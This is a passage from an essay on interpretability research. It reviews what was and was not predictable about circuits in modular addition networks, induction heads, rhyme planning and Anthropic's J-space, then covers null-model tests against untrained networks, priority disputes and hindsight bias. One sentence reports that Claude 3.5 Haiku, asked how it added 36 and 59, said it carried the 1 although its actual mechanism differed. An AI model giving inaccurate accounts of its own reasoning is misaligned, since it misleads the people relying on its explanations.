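where w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees. These functions are the building blocks of the discrete Fourier transform, the standard tool for problems that wrap around. There was an empirical hint as well, because Power's paper on grokking included a plot in which the output weights of a modular addition network had a circular structure.

But the network could have solved the problem in other ways. A programmer would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 when necessary, and a few ReLU neurons can do exactly that. The expression

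ReLU(a+b−112) − ReLU(a+b−113)

is 0 if the sum is below 113 and 1 otherwise, so subtracting 113 times this expression from a + b gives the right answer, s. Scoring each possible answer by 2sc − c² then makes c = s the winner. However, the winner beats its neighbours by only 1, while the scores themselves run into the thousands. Producing a confident answer this way takes large weights, which weight decay discourages. The number line also has a break between 112 and 0, although nothing in the training data marks that point.

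Someone who had considered all this beforehand could have picked Fourier methods as the most likely solution. The strongest mathematical argument for them came later, when researchers proved that this solution maximises the margin in similar networks. The margin is the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one for a given size of weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes that proof. The finding also extends to other network designs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports sparse Fourier patterns in networks that read their input one item at a time.

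Nobody could have predicted which five frequencies Nanda's team would find in their modular addition network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from the 56 available, so if all sets are equally likely, the one they found has 22 bits of surprisal. But knowing which set it was teaches us almost nothing about how networks work in general. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences in the starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up using.

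### Rival algorithms

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They named it the pizza and the original the clock. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of rotating one by the other, then uses the direction of the midpoint to get the answer.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and doubling that gives their sum, 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies towards 8, and doubling that gives 16, or 4 o'clock. Since directions 2 and 8 both give the answer 4, the network has to treat opposite directions alike. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles solves this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

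Zhong's team could tell the two apart because a pizza network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs, while a clock network's does not. Changing the network's width or how much it relied on attention could switch it between the algorithms. A forecaster would have been right to predict circles in both kinds of network, but the trigonometric identities in only one.

Researchers also proposed more than one explanation for networks trained on other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the shuffles of five cards. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues wrote in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition, and proposed a more general algorithm. In it, the network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the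 matrix for each candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the final matrix, which is highest when c is correct. For a rotation by an angle θ, that sum is 2cos θ, so the scores for rotations are twice those of the clock.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles and concluded instead that the neurons sort shuffles by simple facts, such as where the top card ends up. If one shuffle moves the top card to second place and the next moves the second card to third, the combination moves the top card to third. Enough facts like this determine the whole shuffle.

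Both teams supported their explanations with experiments on very similar networks, which shows that even a detailed explanation may not be the only one that fits. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn each into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. Neither was complete enough to give a useful guarantee. Their own combined explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, but for only 45 per cent of the networks they trained. In modular addition, one-layer networks without attention had used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers had used far fewer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these different solutions.

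Large language models don't necessarily add like either of these toy networks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. This matched neither of the guesses the paper describes, that the model had memorised a large table of sums or that it carried digits as people learn to do at school. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the 1.

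### A rule for copying

In 2021 Anthropic researchers, including Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, found that small transformers learn a copying rule. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the model gives "Dursley" a higher probability the next time "Mrs" appears.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" also contains a record of "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the other head, called an induction head, searches for a position with a matching record and copies the token there. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't follow the rule this way, because the first head must write the records before the second can search them.

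The rule was already known to be useful. In 1984 John Cleary and Ian Witten published a text compression method that looks for earlier occurrences of the last few characters and predicts whatever followed them. Anyone who knew about it could have expected a good text predictor to learn something similar. It was harder to foresee that two heads would each carry out a separate part of the rule, or that researchers would be able to identify those parts from the weights.

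In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made the much bolder claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly in every multi-layer model they studied, and induction heads formed during the same short period. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the model's overall loss curve.

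A simple model shows why learning might be abrupt. Suppose the two heads have strengths u and v, and their benefit is u × v because each is useless without the other. If each strength starts at 0.01 and doubles at regular intervals, the benefit is only about 0.006 after three doublings but 0.41 after six. Each head improves slowly until the other is good enough to make it useful. The model makes a sudden change seem natural, but it is easier to think of such a model after seeing the curve.

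The evidence for Olsson's claim was stronger in small models, where the team ran causal interventions. They removed attention heads one at a time and found that, in models with no neuron layers, in-context learning depended mostly on the induction heads. When they changed the architecture to make the first head's job easier, the abrupt improvement came earlier in two-layer models and appeared even in one-layer models. In the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they showed only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time. Something else that formed in the same period could have caused the improvement, and the team described this evidence as correlational.

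Later experiments have weakened the claim for larger models. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed different kinds of heads from 12 language models and tested how well the models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Performance, especially in the larger models, depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact description of the task. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since learning a task from examples is not the same as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. The copying rule is still one of the best-supported mechanisms in the field, but it explains less of what large models do than Olsson's team proposed.

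### Choosing the rhyme first

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described what they had expected to find for one algorithm in a large model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit".

According to Anthropic, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write the second line of a couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They therefore expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one to make sure the last word made sense and the other to make sure it rhymed. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

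They then suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at that point, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" there, it wrote one ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other position. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems made the line end in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. The words before the ending also changed, so the feature did more than replace the last word. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some features.

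How surprising this planning was depends on what one thinks training rewards. Human poets often have a rhyme in mind before they finish a line, so guessing the rhyme makes it easier to predict the words in the middle. Koyena Pal and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that probes could read some of a model's upcoming words from its current activations. On the other hand, the model learns to predict one word at a time, which suggests improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also mention, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, that one might expect little planning because the model always sees the real preceding words during training, so training penalizes it little for having failed to prepare for the next one.

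Hanna and Ameisen also explain why reading a future word from the activations does not prove that a model plans. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need a plan, even though its later outputs are very predictable. They set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also make the model choose earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single positions in the network, counting a position as causally active only if replacing its activations redirects the rhyme.

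### Rhymes in other models

Claude's weights are secret, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) criticised the evidence as a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the much simpler difference-in-means method. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the difference between the average activations for the two rhymes and added it at one token at the end of the first line.

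In most of the models, the second line then had the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without interference. Gemma 2 9B, for example, ended a line with "where true joy will sing" before the change and "bathed in a golden light" after it, so the words before the rhyme had changed too.

Maar and colleagues also deleted the last word of lines that the models had written, removed the first line, and asked the models to fill in the gap. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had written the rest of the line to lead up to that rhyme. The team concluded that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

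Hanna and Ameisen came to a more sceptical conclusion about five Qwen-3 models. They first tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the next word. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. That model had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and removing such features made "an" less likely, so it was planning, though only one word ahead.

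In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention, so this is good evidence of planning. But the models did little to adapt the rest of the second line to the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a rhyme and gave it the beginning of a line to finish, it was about equally likely to produce that rhyme whether that beginning came from a line written with steering or without it.

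They also traced how the models found their rhymes. Late in the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the models retrieve the sound to rhyme with from the end of the first line. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey's team had expected to find in Claude. Their expectation was wrong about Claude, but it may describe smaller models well.

Both later studies found that information about the rhyme is present early and affects the ending. Their results differ on how much the middle of the line depends on it, partly because they tested this differently. A line could pass Maar's test if only its last few words led up to the rhyme, as in a phrase like "in the night". In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepared for short phrases like this, but only in a small minority of couplets. There is much less evidence that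 open models plan a whole line around its last word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do.

### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models use a small set of directions for many kinds of silent reasoning, including planning rhymes. The idea came from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

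The team started by looking for information that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. They named the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. The J-space consists of the activations you can get by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

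In one experiment, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Neither the question nor the answer, 8, includes the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps in 50 two-step questions produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

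The method also found a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet about a soldier marching into the night with "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" at every position in the text changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This single example fits the earlier result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came from a different method.

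In a stronger test, the team checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activations. They built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When the team also held the J-space at its normal values, swapping the outside part changed only 6 per cent of answers.

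Other tasks hardly used the J-space. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was working on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero in the most severe version, but left multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements almost unaffected.

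The team expected a model's reports to match the J-space to some extent, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. They called it "less obvious" that the lens would reveal intermediate steps of reasoning, and "rather surprising" that directions chosen for one property of a workspace also had the others. They also said it was not obvious that language models would develop a workspace, because the brain's version is closely tied to feedback loops that a transformer lacks within a single step, although a workspace would probably be useful to them.

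Earlier work makes some of this less surprising. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in 2025. Researchers had also been reading words from the middle layers for years with a simpler method, the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly. According to the Anthropic paper, the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. The newer part is the evidence that many tasks use the same small set of directions and many others do not.

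The theory predicted which properties to look for, but not how strong they should be. To test whether many processes can read the same information, the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The answer matching the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Nobody had set a pass mark, so supporters can take the result as confirmation and sceptics can point to the failures. The lens may miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and the team has no way to predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

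Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. Their opinion is informed but not disinterested, since Stanislas Dehaene helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They mention that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Some of the results therefore came after outside experts had raised objections, which makes them better tests than experiments designed only by the original team.

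### How much each expectation ruled out

Of these expectations, the one about rhymes could fail most clearly because it ruled out specific results. Lindsey's team expected a particular circuit, with two paths meeting at the last word, and features for the rhyme at the line break did not fit it. They described the expectation only after it had failed and gave no probability, so their account is weaker evidence than a registered forecast. But they had little to gain from inventing a wrong guess that so many people would have shared.

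The expectation behind the J-space was broader but easier to satisfy. It consisted of five properties taken from global workspace theory. These properties are probably related, so finding all of them in one set of directions is less surprising than it would be if they were independent. For example, a direction that affects what a model says in many contexts must connect to many later calculations, so the definition of the J-space already implies some degree of broadcasting.

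Olsson's claim about induction heads extended a mechanism already found in small models to large ones, and it was specific enough that later interventions could provide evidence against it. No one had stated an expectation for modular addition, though someone could have derived one from the mathematics. The mathematics would have predicted the circles, but not whether a network would use them in the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

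## Testing findings against untrained networks

Researchers can still run the same analysis on an untrained network when it is too late to collect forecasts of what it would find. If the finding appears there too, training did not produce it.

This kind of check has a famous precedent in neuroscience. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. These were false alarms caused by the number of tests. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one. If each test gives a false alarm one time in a thousand, testing 10,000 cubes will produce about ten false alarms, even in a dead brain. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from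 each test as the number of tests grows.

### A random network that detects sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many directions in each layer. Some directions correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

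Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers still give "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. Its success is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong. Earlier findings supply an example of each:

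| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary settings | Uncorrected correlations in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Linear probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Rival accounts of networks trained on shuffles |
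| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something else | Treating a readable property as one the network uses |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps mainly with the fourth, because it separates what training added from what any network with the same architecture would show.

### The test step by step

The researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The next step is to build B null models, which lack the structure in question, and run the whole method on each, including training a new probe. The p-value is then

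p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large) / (B + 1).

Suppose the trained network is compared with B = 19 null models and none of them scores as high. Then p = 1/20 = 0.05, because if the trained network were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 and would come first one time in 20. If two null models had scored at least as high as the trained network, p would be 3/20 = 0.15.

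*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The probes used an average over all the words in a sentence, which probably helped the random networks, since individual words reveal a lot about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger or harder test might detect it.

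For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the null models. The third task tested for Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world in a much smaller model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. In this model, much of the map was already in the word vectors, which fits the later finding that simple word vectors contain similar maps.

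A p-value from this test can't fall below 1/(B + 1), however large the effect. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model four times with different random seeds and compared which features were active together before and after. The fine-tuned models differed from the original far more than from each other, by roughly 16 to 19 standard deviations of the differences between runs. But with only four reruns, the smallest p-value the comparison could guarantee was 1/5. A p-value shows how easily the null could produce a result, so readers also need the effect size.

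### Choosing what to scramble

Each kind of null model answers a different question:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Did training produce this structure? |
| Random layers above trained word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method score this well on meaningless labels? |
| Rotated activations | Are individual neurons special, or would any axes do? |
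| Partly trained network | When in training does the structure appear? |
| Network trained on another task | Is the structure specific to this task? |
| Another run of the same training | Is the difference larger than chance differences between runs? |

A badly chosen null can make a test useless or too easy to pass. Rotating the activations suited Bau's claim about neurons, but it would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which could compensate by rotating its own weights.

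Shuffling can make a test too easy to pass. The temperature along a heated rod changes smoothly with position, and so do the activations of most networks that take position as an input. If a researcher shuffles the temperatures among the positions, they no longer change smoothly, and the activations can't predict them. A network with smooth activations will therefore do better on the real temperatures than on the shuffled ones, and pass the test, even if it has learned nothing about heat.

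### Saliency maps and control tasks

Interpretability researchers were comparing trained networks with untrained ones well before 2025. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from a normal classifier with maps from one that had memorised shuffled labels.

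The simplest maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's output, passed both tests. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation did not change even after the team randomised every layer. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

Other methods gave mixed results, which show that judging these maps by eye can be misleading. Several of the methods roughly multiply each pixel's brightness by its effect on the output. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so the product there is zero regardless of the network's weights. The map therefore shows the digit's shape even if the weights are random. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a large image classifier, a bird remained visible in these maps, although the pattern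 of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. Guided Backpropagation modifies gradients by discarding negative values. By 2025 the check had become a tool for designers to test their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

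Probes need a different control, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be a verb, and trained probes to predict the tags. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

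On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The second probe was much better at memorising, so its high score on the real task was weaker evidence about ELMo.

Their comparison with an untrained network also shows why a tie with a null model doesn't prove that training added nothing:

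| What the linear probe read | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layer. But it scores lower on random tags, which shows that words are harder to tell apart in the second layer. To do about as well on the real task, the probe must be getting more help from something ELMo learned about context.

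*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations that make each word easy to identify also make the random tags easier to learn, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the network.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the alternative explanation they want to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To test for this shortcut, one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control,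 so they can distinguish states that are copied successfully from those that aren't, even at the same position.

### Too many explanations

Even when these controls show that there is something to explain, several explanations may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for every possible explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, the pattern that linear probes for disc colour could not detect. The search found 85 circuits that each did the whole task correctly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

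The number overstates the disagreement somewhat. In another network, one explanation labels a neuron "A and B" while another labels the same neuron "not both A and B", which is the same information with 0 and 1 swapped. But other explanations really do conflict, because they differ on which neurons perform the computation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to large language models, which perform many tasks.

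*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show how such conflicts arise. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. It still works if a researcher deletes either neuron, so A alone and B alone each look like the circuit. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

A different intervention shows that the correct circuit contains both A and B. When X = 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, so B alone can't explain the output. The same experiment on B rules out A alone. Comparing the network with a random one would not have helped, since both wrong explanations describe a real mechanism in the trained network. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

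Even the stronger kind of intervention can fail if researchers have too much freedom in interpreting activations. Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers first fit a function, called an alignment map, that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the part that supposedly holds one of the variables from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

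In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which lets the map identify the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models passed 100 per cent of such tests on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, though they could not do the task. A trained network can at best tie with that score, so a significance test against these untrained networks would give p = 1.

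The problem disappears if the map must be linear, but that restriction assumes the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between a simple map that may miss something and a flexible one that can find anything. But they observed that language models needed less complex maps as training progressed, so the map's complexity provides information that the score alone does not. The nonlinear probes in the first Othello study did not have this problem because they failed on the untrained network.

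### Null networks for physics

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, compared every measurement with null models. They studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as those describing how heat spreads or how a wave steepens into a shock. For each of the first six equations, they built a null group of 5 untrained networks and 15 networks trained on the other five equations. They counted a finding only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of that group.

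Of 25 physical quantities, 16 passed with linear probes and 13 with the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder. The heat network solved its equation with an error of 0.1 per cent, but none of its three quantities passed with autoencoder features. Its solution is a smooth bump, which almost any network can represent, so the test had nothing to detect.

The team then wrote down five predictions, with thresholds, before training networks on three new equations. All five held. For one equation, a probe accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with 15 per cent at the 95th percentile of the null networks. One prediction was that the result for the size of the solution, which any network should represent, would not exceed the null by the required margin. This shows that the test could distinguish what networks learn in training from what untrained networks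 also represent.

One network failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98 per cent, but its autoencoder features still beat the null on all four quantities. Patil and colleagues report that failed networks do lose the individual terms of their equations, so those terms are a better sign of learning than the broader quantities.

### Patterns that seem to need no test

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a young field should rely less on tests like these. A test compares known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider. A score can also be precise yet measure the wrong thing. For example, in their own work on sparse autoencoders, the statistics for a new training method looked promising until someone inspected the features.

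One proposal is to look for the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it cannot come from noise or from the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, could tell that the cells he saw through his microscope were real without a statistical test. An example from neural networks is the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the weights between two neurons form a five-by-five grid, and the positive and negative ones trace out a curve. If the signs were random, any particular arrangement would have a probability of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. The researcher did not choose the arrangement beforehand, so we should also count others that would have looked just as striking. If there were a million of those, the probability of seeing one by chance would be about 3 per cent, so a single grid is not overwhelming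 evidence. With two grids, and still a million striking arrangements, the probability falls below one in a billion. The weights between curve detectors form many such grids. The pattern also cannot come from an input image, because the weights are read directly from the network.

Saliency maps can look highly structured, but the structure may come from the photograph. Olah and Jermyn make this point and say that structure can't establish what such maps show. Researchers have to consider every possible source of a pattern, which is hard to do by eye. One possible source is the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single layer of random filters can produce saliency maps that resemble the output of an edge detector.

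The two approaches disagree less than they appear to, because looking at a pattern can show that it isn't noise, and a comparison with random weights can show whether training produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from its proposed tests.

### Beating the null and surprising the experts

If a structure is stronger in a trained network than in an untrained one, the architecture and random weights alone don't explain it. The comparison doesn't show that the network uses the structure, that the proposed explanation is the only one, or that the finding should surprise anyone.

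Suppose a trained network beats all 100 null models. If it were no different from them, this would happen at most once in 101 times, a surprisal of about 6.7 bits. But few experts believe that training does nothing. For an expert who gave the trained network a 95 per cent chance of winning, the surprisal would be only 0.07 bits. In a real example of this gap, the physics networks beat the null by a huge margin on the diffusion term, as the team had predicted.

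That expert would be much more surprised if the trained network failed to beat the null, a result that would carry 4.3 bits of surprise. Adebayo's team wrote "to our surprise" about saliency maps that stayed the same after the network's learned weights were randomized.

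## Who deserves credit, and for what

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about what research teams added to existing knowledge, partly because two groups of them were reading different papers. Comparing a trained network with untrained ones doesn't settle this, because it shows only what training added to the network.

### Two groups with different reading lists

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the split between two groups of interpretability researchers. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were analysing what networks had learned about grammar, and from 2018 they had their own popular workshop. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" separately, in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated research on image classifiers.

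Circuits were a new approach in computer vision. But when Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers there had already been using probes, studying single neurons and intervening on them for about five years. Many of the newcomers who followed came from AI safety. They shared results on forums rather than in journals, and popular beginners' guides often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

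Members of the older group complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing the group's tools. A clear example is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group and so have a side in the dispute, but the dates are easy to check.

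Stephen Casper, a member of the AI safety community, made a similar complaint in 2023. He argued that "polysemanticity" and "superposition" were largely new names for entanglement, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described in 2012. A network is entangled if it represents separate properties of its input, such as an object's shape and colour, with the same units. By 2020 there was a large literature on disentangling networks, but the essay that made polysemantic neurons famous mentioned it only in passing, without citations. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

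The charge of merely renaming an old idea is stronger against polysemantic neurons than against superposition. If a layer's neurons mix cats and cars, a rotation can separate the two features, but no rotation can give five features their own dimensions when the layer has only two, so superposition is more than a new name.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues also gave a useful warning in 2019, when they proved that no one can identify the true underlying properties of unlabelled data without making assumptions about the data or the model. Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. But it gave people a reason to ask early on whether that assumption was enough, and to be less surprised when autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

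Readers who disagreed with Casper replied that anyone can find a precursor for almost any paper by searching the literature. They thought the test should be whether the older work made the same points and ran similar experiments. One also argued that restating an idea can be valuable because people don't notice everything that follows from what they already know. Casper agreed, but thought that in this case the new names had mainly isolated two groups working on the same problem.

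Superposition has precedents in the overlapping codes of 1980s and 1990s connectionist research, but "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed exactly when a trained network starts to pack in extra features. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, earlier studies had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Credit for activation patching as a technique belongs to papers from 2020, and later teams deserve credit only for what they discovered with it.

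These disputes are about priority, which depends on what was already published. A reader who doesn't know a 2018 paper can still be surprised by a 2023 paper that repeats it. For example, by 2019 researchers had found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Anyone who knew this had some reason to expect the readable autoencoder features that another team reported in random transformers in 2025.

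### "I would have predicted that"

Once people know a result, they find it easier to identify precursors and reasons to have expected it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect experimentally in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57 per cent. Others read, falsely, that the Gurkas had won and gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among people who were not told the outcome. In all 24 comparisons,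 participants gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it occurred.

Fischhoff then asked new participants to ignore what they had been told, and asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome. Neither instruction helped much:

| Task for people who knew the outcome | Average rise in its probability |
|---|---|
| Judge how probable it was | 10.8 points |
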